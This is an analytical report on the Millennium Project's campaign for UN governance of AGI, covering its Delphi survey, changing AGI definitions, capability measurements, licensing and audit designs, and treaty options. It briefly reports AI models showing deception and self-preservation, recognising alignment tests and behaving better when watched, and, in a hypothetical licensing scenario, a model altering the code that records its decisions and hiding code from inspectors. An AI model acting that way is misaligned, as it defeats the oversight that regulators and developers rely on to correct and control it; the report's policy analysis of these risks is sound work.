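The Project's best defence is Gordon's view that a Delphi is for collecting ideas, not for measuring what a wider population thinks. Wood took the same position about a related survey, Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, whose results fed into the Project's study. The survey carries a notice that it is not an opinion poll, even of experts, and that the organisers would select comments for quality.

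Survey researchers accept this distinction. Baker, Blumberg and colleagues (2010), in *AAPOR Report on Online Panels*, advised against using volunteer panels to estimate what a population thinks, but said they can suit other purposes. The defence works for the comments and the list of proposals, but not for the percentages when the Project uses them to rank models, or for the claim that most of the panel agreed on something.

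The survey is valuable as a collection of ideas. In response to the final, open-ended question, one participant proposed a system like civil aviation, in which countries license pilots, mechanics and parts under their own rules while the UN coordinates. Another preferred the way governments regulate medicines, where a company must test its product and report the results before selling it, and regulators can withdraw the licence if harm appears later. A third suggested voluntary certification that investors and company boards would come to demand.

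Some of the most useful comments challenged the approach. One participant argued that compulsory registration would lead developers to work in secret. They wanted to offer early access to advanced chips and research to developers who agreed to monitoring, and thought trade blocs and military alliances would have more influence over developers than individual countries would. Another doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe by examining its internal states, and would judge it only by its actions. Boris Grozdanoff, one of the few to sign a comment, put the chance of a "singularity event" within six years at 90% and expected people to be unable to control what followed, which would make most of the 41 requirements useless.

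Some comments also appear to have changed the proposals. One participant noted that promoting healthy behaviour can count as manipulation, and in the summary the ban on psychological techniques has an exception for mutual consent, such as in a weight-loss programme. Another suggested treating self-improvement separately from self-replication, and the recommendation now requires supervision for one and guidelines for the other. After a comment that an AGI should sometimes be able to turn itself off, the corresponding rule gained an exception for a "predetermined procedure". The Project doesn't explain these edits, but they closely follow what participants wrote.

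Other objections had no visible effect on the summary. One person suggested giving national agencies access to an AGI's code, because some countries would not accept random UN checks, but the summary still recommends those checks. It also still recommends Asimov's three laws.

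## Where does the Project draw the line between narrow AI and AGI, and does it hold?

The Millennium Project's campaign depends on a distinction between governing AGI and governing narrow AI. The Project argues that UN bodies, governments and business associations have written their principles mostly for narrow AI, and that AGI needs its own rules. But the Project and its allies have changed where they say AGI begins, and by Glenn's latest definition, AGI may already exist.

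### How the definition changed

For Phase 1, The Millennium Project defined AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its code and act autonomously on novel and complex problems, with strategies similar to or better than a person's. It classed the AI of the time as artificial narrow intelligence (ANI). It defined artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AGI that had become independent of people and pursued its own goals without their understanding or control.

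In Phase 2 the team kept this definition and illustrated it with an AGI that, given an objective, could query data sources, phone people and rewrite its own code to gain the abilities it needed. The team classed generative AI, which answers questions and writes code and reports, as ANI, along with systems that diagnose cancer or drive a car.

The Council of Presidents used nearly the same wording in its Seoul Declaration of 2024, which David Wood quotes in dw2's *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025). The former presidents admitted that no definition was universally accepted but were sure that current AI "does not have these capabilities".

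The AGI Panel's 2025 report defines AGI more simply, as AI that matches or surpasses people on most cognitive tasks. A system could meet this definition without being able to change itself.

A year later, Glenn's slides for the Council of Presidents, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), divided AGI into three stages. Early AGI equals or surpasses human intelligence in "diverse cognitive tasks", and Glenn noted that some people think it has arrived. Mid AGI can rewrite its own code and improve itself, with each improvement helping it make the next. He thought it could come in two to five years and that, without regulation, people might not be able to turn it off. Later AGI is the transition to a superintelligence beyond human control.

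The ability to edit code was part of the definition of AGI in 2023 but now belongs to the middle stage. What the Project used to call AGI is therefore close to Glenn's mid AGI, and his early AGI includes systems the Project would once have called ANI. In April 2024 the Project wrote that many experts thought AGI possible in three to five years, or 2027 to 2029. Glenn's range for mid AGI is 2028 to 2031. So although early AGI may have arrived ahead of schedule, AGI as originally defined is now expected a year or two later than before.

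The campaign hasn't fully adjusted to this. The Club of Rome's *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*, which Glenn co-signed, says that current AI systems "serve limited purposes like medical diagnosis or report writing". The next paragraph says that the journal *Nature* had already announced early forms of AGI. A diplomat reading both could reasonably ask which systems the proposed special session would cover.

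### Do the systems of late 2026 qualify?

| Version | Requirement | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | General-purpose | Yes |
| 2023 | Learns | Ambiguous |
| 2023 | Edits its code | Ambiguous |
| 2023 | Acts autonomously | Partly |
| 2023 | Handles novel problems as well as people do | Yes in mathematics and much of programming, partly elsewhere |
| 2025 | Matches people on most cognitive tasks | Ambiguous |
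| 2026, early AGI | Matches people on diverse cognitive tasks | Yes |
| 2026, mid AGI | Rewrites its code and improves itself recursively | Partly |
| 2026, later AGI | Turns into a superintelligence beyond control | No |

The best figures on autonomy come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its researchers give the same tasks to skilled people and to a model, then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

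METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work unsupervised. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear criteria for success. The people METR timed were new to each task, as a freelancer would be, so someone who knew the project might have been much faster. The result shows a great deal of autonomy in software work, but it is weak evidence of whether a model could run a hospital or a negotiation.

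Models do worse where a computer can't check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tried six models on real tasks from its own office. It reports in *Our latest work* that none met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two that lead its index of capabilities.

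*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The gap suggests that ordinary research work is much messier than METR's tests, but it doesn't refute METR's measurements, because Naam is criticizing what other people have projected from the chart.

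Models probably match people on "most" cognitive tasks if every kind of exam question, calculation and translation counts as a task, but probably not yet if tasks are weighted by the hours people spend on them at work. Early AGI is an easier test, because "diverse" could mean a few dozen very different tasks, and models that prove theorems, write software and draft reports pass it comfortably.

"Edit its code" has at least two meanings. In the weaker sense, an agent edits its code when it writes itself a new tool halfway through a job. Agents do this routinely, and it is close to the Project's own example from 2024. But it leaves the model's weights unchanged, and a model's abilities lie mainly in those weights, the numbers that developers set by training, rather than in the comparatively short program that runs them. In the more demanding sense, a model would have to redesign itself or train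 its successor.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detail on this second kind. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* measures how much research AI does as well. The figures appear in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, but it did none of the work fully autonomously. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Because Anthropic used its own model as the judge, the result is only a rough estimate, but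 the rise since February is too large to dismiss.

METR also examined Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's central finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own work probably explained most of the acceleration. This is a partial form of the recursive improvement that defines mid AGI, because people still choose the direction and supervise the work.

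The Project's requirement that an AGI "learn" is even vaguer, because the definition doesn't specify which kind of learning counts. Every model learns in training and can use what it reads during a conversation, but developers normally don't change its weights after release.

### Reasons for a separate category

Rules for tools assume that a person is responsible for what the tool does. One Delphi participant argued that a knife does good or harm depending on who holds it, whereas with AGI "the actor can be the system itself". Another went further, comparing ANI to tools and AGI to people. This participant wrote that governments legislate for the use of tools but should consult people and reach agreements with them.

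The AGI Panel mainly argued that the damage might be permanent, because people may be unable to restore reliable oversight once autonomous, self-improving systems run important infrastructure. Regulators usually learn from accidents, as they did with aircraft and medicines, but they can't if the first serious accident ends their control, so they would need rules and warning signs beforehand. Since international institutions take years to build, the Panel wanted an observatory to track progress towards AGI and alert governments.

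There is also a political reason to treat AGI separately. The former presidents noted in Seoul that UNESCO, the OECD, the G7 and others had worked mainly on narrower AI. A separate agenda item gives diplomats a reason to discuss loss of control, which more immediate problems can easily crowd out. Yoshua Bengio says this has happened on the UN Scientific Panel.

These are good reasons to prepare for autonomous AI, but they don't establish a boundary between AGI and earlier systems. The AGI Panel supported its warning with evidence of deception and self-preservation in existing models, and Glenn's slides list some of them, including OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All of these were narrow AI by the Project's 2023 and 2024 definitions. A terrorist who wanted help with a biological weapon also wouldn't need a model that could rewrite its own code.

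### Reasons against it

The Project's distinction causes a problem in the survey's proposal for a UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI, which 41% of raters expected to be highly effective. The Project assigned frontier models, the most capable general systems of the day, to the narrow AI division. That division would therefore regulate both software for reading X-rays and the models that now lead a quarter of Anthropic's research, while the AGI division would have nothing to regulate yet.

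Several participants foresaw the difficulty. One expected that telling ANI from AGI would be "very complicated" in practice and would create conflict. Another predicted that the divisions would argue over which was responsible for new cases. A third pointed out that the split depended on definitions that might keep changing, as they did. A fourth saw no clear distinction between governing the two kinds but thought having both divisions would do no great harm.

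Other participants suggested ways to govern AI without separating narrow AI from AGI. One proposed the strictest governance for the parts of society where AI could do the most economic, emotional or physical damage. Another wanted regulators to focus on applications, not the underlying technology. Both ideas would work for AI used in a hospital or a bank, but neither deals well with a model that causes harm inside the company developing it, before it has any application.

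A separate category for AGI also gives developers and governments a reason to delay. If strict duties apply only to AGI, a developer benefits from insisting that its newest model is still narrow, and a government that doesn't want to burden its own industry can accept that claim. If people keep redefining AGI as the tools improve, as Lambert Hogenhout observed in Phase 1, the stricter rules might never take effect.

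### Computation or tested ability?

A treaty could avoid the word AGI and rely on a measurement, such as the limit on training operations that Jaan Tallinn proposed in Phase 1. A major advantage of such a limit is that it can be applied before training starts, because a developer can estimate the number of operations in advance and inspectors can look for the chips and electricity that a large run needs.

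However, the link between computation and ability is weakening. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A treaty that started at 10^26 would have missed them. backslashN (2026), in a forum comment, *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying computation. Another user replied that Kaplan had written "most", so the strongest models may have used more. Even then, a limit that caught only those models would miss others that recently counted as the best in the world. Negotiators could set a lower limit, but that would mean inspecting many harmless projects.

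OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree on loss levels and not go past one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. But, as Kaplan explains, pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

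Tests of ability are closer to what regulators care about, but they are slower and harder to keep up to date. METR runs each task six times, has reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating, and typically needs at least one or two weeks per model. Its tests can also become too easy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. METR warned in May 2026 that results above 16 hours were unreliable, and published results from harder tasks in November. Nobody could have reliably applied a treaty limit of 20 hours during those six months.

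Access is another problem. After reading METR's study of Anthropic, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check this conclusion.

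Glenn's slides include a more specific trigger, which he attributes to the chief executive of Microsoft AI. People should shut a system down when it can improve itself by rewriting its code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously, all without human involvement. An evaluator could test for each of these, but by the Project's own reasoning, waiting for all four would probably be too late. In 2024 the Project described a system that sets its own goals and acts independently of human control as ASI. Glenn also thinks people might already be unable to turn off mid AGI, which only has to meet the first condition.

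The two kinds of measurement work better together. Computation could identify most of the models that need testing, and the test results could determine what their developers must do. Evaluators would also need the right to test smaller models that perform unexpectedly well.

### What a disputed trigger would do to a treaty

Suppose a treaty requires a licence for AGI, and a company releases a model that does many kinds of work as well as people but can't retrain itself. Its government cites the 2023 definition and calls the model narrow. A rival government cites Glenn's first stage and demands an inspection. Both are relying on texts from the same campaign, and the treaty is least clear when the stakes are highest. If negotiators chose early AGI as the trigger, the treaty would cover many models already in use, and everyone who sells them would oppose it. If they chose mid AGI, the treaty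 could remain unused while companies built the systems that Glenn most fears.

The campaign has produced a partial solution. According to Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session*, an open letter shortly before the publication of State of the Future 20.0 asked for a single UN convention on AI, with one section on ANI and another on AGI. Some rules would then apply to a disputed model whatever its label, and governments would argue only about how strict those rules should be. The AGI Panel's plan for a framework convention goes further, with red lines or tripwires for development and stronger action at each higher tier of risk. Governments could assign a model to a tier by its tested abilities without anyone having to declare that AGI had arrived.

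They would still have to decide who bears the burden of proof. If a regulator must show that a model belongs in a higher tier, the company can gain time by withholding evidence. Requiring the company to show that its model belongs in a lower tier would remove that advantage, although small developers might struggle to pay for the tests.

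## What would a UN convention and agency on AGI do, and could they work?

The campaign wants the UN General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI. The AGI Panel's 2025 report proposes four agenda items: an observatory to track progress towards AGI, a system for certifying safe AGI, a framework convention, and a study of whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible. The report covers all four in about seven pages. In other papers, Glenn and the Millennium Project describe how day-to-day regulation would work, with national bodies licensing AGI and a UN agency checking those bodies.

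### What the AGI Panel proposed

UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), the Dutch edition of the Panel's report, gives six reasons for acting now. The first is that people could lose control of AGI permanently. States or terrorists could also use AGI to build weapons of mass destruction. They could use it to attack power grids, banks and health services. A few countries or companies might dominate the world economy, which could cause mass unemployment and even war. AGI systems might form their own goals and try to overpower people. Finally, without global governance, humanity could miss out on benefits such as cures for cancer.

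One institution would struggle to address all six of the Panel's reasons. Testing a model before release may show whether it helps people make weapons, but a perfectly safe and obedient AGI could still give its owner too much power. The Panel would address that danger by sharing the benefits fairly, which depends more on agreements about money and access than on inspectors. The sixth reason is also an argument for building AGI, so the Panel is not asking for a ban.

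The observatory would follow AGI research and warn governments early. The AGI Panel wants it to draw on the UN Scientific Panel, which, according to the UN, has 40 members and will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. The two bodies would overlap. In a statement quoted by Glenn, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, regrets that it has no working group on AGI. Glenn suggests creating one, which would be cheaper and quicker than setting up an observatory. Either the working group or the observatory would need information about companies' unreleased models, and the AGI Panel doesn't explain how to get it.

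In the Dutch edition, and in the English text that dw2 quotes, the paragraph under the certification heading repeats a general sentence from earlier in the report and doesn't mention certification. This looks like an editing mistake. Glenn describes the certification system in his 2025 essay *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*. The system would collect the best safety practices and certify how developers build, secure and use AGI. It would also verify that an AGI shares human values, stays under control and doesn't deceive people, which is much harder.

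The third proposal is a framework convention. The Panel cites *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a Canadian think tank paper by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues. Governments would agree on aims and institutions first and negotiate detailed duties later, in protocols. The convention would sort AGI into tiers of risk. Standards and licences would apply to some tiers, and countries would set up joint research facilities for riskier systems. The convention would also set red lines that no developer may cross, or tripwires, which are abilities that trigger agreed precautions when they first appear in a model. The Panel doesn't say how many tiers there should be, where they begin or who assigns a model to one. A framework convention can leave these questions open, but governments are most likely to disagree on them.

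The Panel is most cautious about the agency. It asks only for a feasibility study, if possible a fast one, and notes that AGI is far more complicated to govern than nuclear energy. In its conclusion, however, it lists an agency among the measures that would make a good outcome more likely, without waiting for the study's result. The Panel also concludes that the whole framework must be enforceable, but none of its four proposals includes a means of enforcement. A draft treaty may add one. In May 2026 Glenn listed the draft among the next steps, and the Future of Life Institute was working on it under José Villalobos, a Panel member.

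### One developer, from application to breach

Under the licensing system proposed in The Millennium Project's Phase 2 report, developers would have to prove in an independent audit that their AGI is safe and aligned with recognised values. National bodies would grant licences on the basis of that audit, and the UN agency would certify those bodies' procedures. After release, narrow AI systems would keep auditing the AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, an earlier paper for the European Commission, Glenn explains that yearly audits, like those of company accounts, would not be enough because an AGI that keeps rewriting its code would soon differ from the system the auditors had examined.

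Suppose a company called Halden, in a country that has joined the convention, trains a model it believes is an AGI and keeps detailed records of the work, as Glenn's paper requires. Nobody inspects Halden's work at this stage. Glenn lists as an open question how to verify that a developer is following the rules before the audit. He also describes the audit as happening before public use, so Halden could run the model in its own laboratory for months without a licence. If the model learned to improve itself there, the danger Glenn fears most would arise before Halden had applied for one. In 2026 he wrote of licences for both "development and use", which would give regulators power over this stage if development includes training.

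Halden then applies and has to prove that the model is safe and aligned, but no technique for proving this exists. One participant in the Project's survey couldn't see what would count as proof, since people can't prove this about each other. Glenn hoped that very complex simulations, perhaps on quantum computers, would allow an AGI's values to be tested in many more situations, but expected this to take ten to twenty years. Until then, Halden can offer only test results, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The AGI Panel cites research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet often recognised that researchers were testing its alignment.

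The national regulator accepts the results and grants a licence. Glenn would like the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, to help draft the licensing law. The UN agency's role is less clear, because the Project has it certify a country's licensing procedures in one place and the licence itself in another. A small agency could check procedures, but checking every licence would take an enormous staff. If the agency found Halden's regulator too lenient, it could withhold its certificate, but the Project attaches no penalty to that.

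Once customers begin to use the model, auditing software inside it reports to the government and the UN. A survey participant doubted that narrow AI could do this job, because checking whether an AGI has broken a rule may require judging whether it has violated an ethical principle. The participant thought such software could at most track well-defined indicators. Glenn seems to have had a similar doubt. In the most hopeful scenario in his paper, the UN agency uses an AGI to help govern the others, because nothing less can keep up with them. Somebody would then have to audit that AGI too. Glenn also asks whether an AGI could hide its new code from inspectors, and whether it is possible to build an off-switch into an AGI at all.

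Eight months later, the auditing software detects that the model has altered the code that records its decisions. Built-in software should now pause the model and start an investigation. If it does, the regulator can suspend the licence until Halden fixes the fault.

But suppose the model keeps running and Halden calls the change a routine update. The regulator wants to shut it down, but the government depends on Halden for its own work and overrules the regulator. In Glenn's scenario, the treaty authorises Interpol to freeze the AGI immediately in a case like this. Interpol passes information and requests between national police forces. It has no officers who could force their way into a data centre, and it cannot stop a program remotely. The UN agency could try to interrupt Halden's supply of chips and electricity, but the Project reserves this for serious repeat offenders and expects the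 agency to do it with governments, including the one protecting Halden. Copies of the model on servers in other countries would keep running in any case.

If the model has done damage by then, a court must decide who pays. Glenn lists the auditor, the licensing body, the programmer, the company and the user as candidates but doesn't choose among them.

Research might eventually produce better tests and auditing software, but the agency could overrule Halden's government only if countries had given it that power in advance.

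### Seven models, and why Glenn prefers a TransInstitution

Glenn argues in his paper for the European Commission that a system for governing AGI must adapt as quickly as AGI changes, be enforceable worldwide, and exist before AGI does. He considers each condition unfeasible on its own and writes that "taken together, it seems impossible", but adds that people once thought the same about human flight and landing on the moon. The comparison is not very encouraging, because neither achievement required rival countries to accept the same rules.

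He then gives a short verdict on seven models.

| Model | Glenn's verdict |
|---|---|
| An agency with enforcement powers, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the World Trade Organization | Easiest to understand, but probably too static |
| A scientific panel like the one on climate change, combined with treaties | Has not produced a governance system for the climate |
| An international science and technology organisation that works through online information | Useful for choosing and using an AGI, but nothing shows that information alone could govern how AGI evolves |
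| Global coordinating committees, backed by national sanctions, court rulings and insurance premiums | Flexible, but developers could avoid the standards in too many ways |
| Audits and licences based on UN or industry standards | Would influence what people buy, but every country would have to ratify it |
| Different functions for existing bodies, such as those for telecommunications, trade and intellectual property | Likely to happen in part, but not enough to cover every AGI |
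| A decentralised, semi-autonomous TransInstitution | Possibly the most effective, but the hardest to establish |

Glenn holds the models to different standards. He criticises the licensing model because all countries would have to ratify it, but a TransInstitution with real authority would also need their consent. The TransInstitution would probably rank last if the models were judged on whether governments could set them up before AGI arrives, since Glenn himself describes both it and the semi-autonomous organisation as new concepts.

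Glenn prefers a TransInstitution because he expects companies to develop AGI whether or not governments take part, while regulation can't happen without governments. A body run by governments alone might not understand the technology, and one run by companies would have no legal authority. A TransInstitution would bring both together with universities and civil society, and software could do its routine work faster than a committee. About half the raters in the Project's Delphi expected a version of this model to be highly effective.

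The weakness is that companies would help run the body that regulates them. Glenn's paper doesn't say how many votes they would have or who would choose the civil society members. One survey participant thought settling the membership might be harder than solving the technical problems. The same person asked how a few people could watch over millions of AGI systems, and compared the task to one controller handling all the world's air traffic. In his 2025 essay, Glenn calls for a "UN multi-stakeholder AGI agency", probably to get the advantages of a TransInstitution inside an institution that governments already recognise. He would still have to explain how private members could take part in decisions to punish a state.

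### What existing institutions inspect and enforce

The Millennium Project points out that nuclear energy and civil aviation have international regimes while AGI has none. The UN Secretary-General set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023, and its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined these precedents.

| Field | What the institution checks | What follows from a violation | Main difference from AI |
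|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy (IAEA) | Nuclear activities in the 182 countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements | Public censure and possible action by the Security Council | Nuclear energy needs specific materials, and states control much of the supply |
| Civil aviation (International Civil Aviation Organization, ICAO) | How well countries apply shared safety and security standards | Loss of access to other countries' markets | Civil and military aircraft are easy to tell apart |
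| Climate (Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change) | Scientific research, but no countries or companies | Nothing directly, though its reports inform treaty negotiations | AI changes faster than the climate |

The AGI Panel mentions the IAEA, but the Project's licensing design is closer to aviation, where national authorities license and the international body audits the states. Aviation also offers a better way to enforce the rules than Interpol does. If Halden's government refused to act, other countries could bar Halden's model until a regulator they trusted had examined it. A ban would hurt a company that wanted to sell its AGI abroad, but it would do little about a military system or a model that a company used only for its own research.

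ICAO is also a counterexample to Glenn's objection that agencies with enforcement powers are too static. The advisory body credits ICAO with consistent safety checks even as the technology evolves. But aircraft change much more slowly than AI systems, so an AI regulator would have to work much faster.

The IAEA depends on a bargain in which countries accept safeguards in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. The AGI Panel's promise to distribute AGI's benefits fairly could give countries a similar reason to accept safeguards. It would have to include something valuable, such as computing power or early access to advanced models, because countries can already use many AI systems without signing anything. The survey also proposes pooling the most powerful chips in supervised centres, but the nuclear precedent for this is less encouraging. The advisory body notes that an early plan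 to pool nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes didn't work out as intended.

Climate science is the precedent for the observatory. The advisory body thinks the climate panel has made cooperation easier because negotiators no longer have to argue over every fact. Glenn cites climate change as a warning that the world can know about a danger for decades and still not control it. Both are right, which suggests that an observatory would be worth having but would not restrain anyone by itself.

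Another precedent, the Financial Action Task Force, operates without a treaty. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its members review one another, and countries or companies that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations. A group of governments could start a similar body for AI while the UN is still discussing a convention.

### Could anyone verify it, and would the great powers join?

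A survey participant observed that international control had worked badly for drugs, land mines and biological weapons, even though inspectors could physically examine them, and expected software to be harder to control. Glenn writes that uranium can't rewrite its own atomic code and isn't smarter than people, by which he means that AGI needs more careful governance than nuclear energy. But these differences are also a reason to doubt that inspection would work.

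The best reply is to inspect computers instead of programs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty on this basis. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would require monitoring of any training run above 10^22 operations and prohibit runs above 10^24. It would also prohibit further training of an existing model above 10^23 operations. Its rules for computing clusters would start at the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are specialised AI chips made by Nvidia.

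The MIRI draft would require much more of countries than the AGI Panel's proposals, because it would ban all training runs above a fixed size, while the Panel wants standards, licences and some red lines. The ban would also be easier to check, because an inspector can count chips and estimate operations without knowing whether a model has good values. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) argues that the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries implemented it today, but that new methods of developing AI could weaken it. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher also acknowledged that it would be hard to distinguish harmless AI work from dangerous work.

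Proof of alignment is a more serious problem for Glenn's design than verification. The AGI Panel writes that leading developers have no viable proposal for preventing the worst risks with high confidence. If that is true, an honest regulator would have to reject every application, and the licensing system would amount to a ban on AGI. If the regulator accepted weaker evidence, the public would wrongly take a licence as proof of alignment. As a compromise, one participant suggested that developers first prove that a model doesn't cross specific red lines, such as copying itself or advising terrorists on biological weapons. This would give regulators something definite to test, though passing wouldn't show that a model was safe in general.

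The futurist David Wood has moved towards a ban for similar reasons. In his dw2 review of Glenn's book, he says he now cares less about governing AGI as it arrives than about pausing work on systems that could become self-improving. The pause would last until people could be highly confident of a beneficial result. Wood estimated the chance that the world would pause at about two in three, while one reader put it at one in a hundred. Wood concedes that governments would struggle to define what to pause and to make every country comply. A pause would spare regulators from judging an AGI's values, but it would need at least as much international agreement as licensing does.

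That agreement may be out of reach. One participant noted that a UN agency can't easily enforce rules in sovereign countries, and so wanted it to rely on persuasion. Glenn replies that fear of an uncontrolled nuclear arms race produced agreements during the Cold War, and that fear of an uncontrolled AGI race should do the same. This depends on governments fearing the race more than losing it. In his paper for the European Commission, Glenn makes the more practical suggestion that the European Union write its own treaty text and offer it to the others. A finished text would save time, but it would not make the United States or China more willing to sign.

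In an online post, MIRI argues that a treaty could work without every country joining, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter projects elsewhere. This is a good answer to the worry that a small country might become a refuge for AGI developers, but it doesn't cover a great power's refusal to join, since MIRI's plan relies on the United States and China to lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist.

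### Would an agency concentrate power, and is decentralised AGI safer?

The AGI Panel wants to stop AGI from concentrating power, but an agency strong enough to do so would be powerful itself. In the Project's fullest design, the agency could examine any AGI's code at random times, keep its own software inside every licensed system, and help cut off a company's access to chips. An attacker who took over that software could reach every licensed system at once. One survey participant worried about the agency's staff and wanted them to have secure jobs, pay high enough to make bribery pointless, and protection for themselves and their families against threats from criminals.

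One way to limit the danger is to leave most powers with national regulators and let the UN agency check only how those regulators work. Countries would then depend less on a single institution, but Halden's government could protect Halden more easily. The agency's founders can't avoid this trade-off. They could reduce it by requiring several countries to approve any emergency measure, though that would slow the response.

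Joint development would concentrate power even more. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English treaty for such a project, though its author calls the note work in progress and doesn't plan to pursue the idea. An international project could end the race between its members, but whoever controlled it might control the most powerful technology in the world. The AGI Panel's proposal for joint research facilities raises the same concern on a smaller scale.

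Ben Goertzel's alternative is to prevent any single owner from controlling AGI. The Project asked its survey panel about a version of this, using his SingularityNET as the example. One supporter argued that developers should make large models open so that everyone can see how they evolve and work on defences when someone misuses them. The supporter also thought that technology moved too fast for regulators and that decentralised systems would usually get around them.

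Openness would make it harder for a company or government to develop AGI in secret, but it would not give everyone equal power. One participant predicted a class system of AGIs, in which many would be free and trustworthy but individually powerless, and numerous others, backed by corporations or governments, would be very powerful. Another objected that without ownership nobody is accountable. Openness also conflicts with the off-switch that most of the panel wanted, because nobody can recall a program once thousands of people have copies. In one scenario in Glenn's paper, a superintelligence emerges unnoticed from the interactions of many AGIs, some of them decentralised.

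Goertzel and Glenn partly agree, however. In his foreword to Glenn's book, Goertzel calls for a "globally participatory approach" to governing AGI. He is sceptical of treaties between governments but wants many kinds of people to have a say, which is also the idea behind the TransInstitution.

### Too early or too late?

Several participants thought the UN was too slow and too political for AGI, and one described all existing institutions as "dangerously slow". Glenn agrees that treaties take a long time and concludes that governments should start immediately. His timelines are hard to reconcile. In his paper for the European Commission, he wrote that a treaty and a governance system might take "ten, twenty, or more years". In *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (November 2025), he wanted both national licensing and an international agency within three years.

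The longer estimate is a problem for the campaign. Glenn (2026) insists that licensing systems and a UN agency must be in place before anyone releases AGI on the internet, but by his own account early AGI may already be here, and self-improving AGI could follow within two to five years. On those figures, only the three-year plan could succeed, and he gives no example of countries creating such a treaty and agency that quickly. Wood suggests starting with a simpler agreement among fewer countries and strengthening it as support grows. His approach seems more realistic, and the Financial Action Task Force shows that an institution can begin that way.

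Other critics say it is too early to regulate AGI and that new institutions would hold back innovation. Glenn calls this short-sighted and replies that a licensing system would take years to create, during which nothing would restrain developers. His reply may reassure developers, but it also implies that regulation might arrive after the systems it was meant to control.

In 2024 the UN's own advisory body on AI decided that it was too early for an agency. It wrote that nobody had yet made the case for one with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It recommended a small AI office in the UN Secretariat instead. But it named developments that might justify an agency later: the prospect of AI systems that people can't control or contain, systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence.

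The AGI Panel would say that the first of these conditions is already met. The advisory body required only the prospect of uncontrollable systems, and the Panel's main argument is that this prospect exists. The advisory body also warned that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to emerge. Jaan Tallinn served on both bodies, but the advisory body's 2024 report was a majority consensus and may not reflect his view of the agency.

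The formal proposals are therefore closer to each other than the campaign's language suggests. The advisory body wanted experts to keep watch and commission research on whether the UN needs an agency, and the AGI Panel asks for a feasibility study, which would commit governments to very little. The Panel's report doesn't list possible functions for an agency, but the study could start from the advisory body's list, which includes setting safety standards, investigating incidents, verifying compliance and coordinating emergency responses.

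## How far has the campaign got at the United Nations?

By December 2026 the campaign had won over a group of former General Assembly presidents, but no member state had publicly asked for the special session on AGI that the Millennium Project had wanted since 2024. The UN had meanwhile set up a scientific panel and a series of conferences on AI in general, not AGI specifically.

### From an open letter to an expert panel

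The public campaign began on 9 September 2024 with The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), sent to Philémon Yang, the incoming President of the General Assembly. The World Academy of Art and Science and the World Futures Studies Federation helped organise it, and 230 people signed it. The signatories asked Yang to convene a special session on AGI, at which governments would create a "committee of the willing" to draft a UN convention on AI. The convention might then lead to a UN agency.

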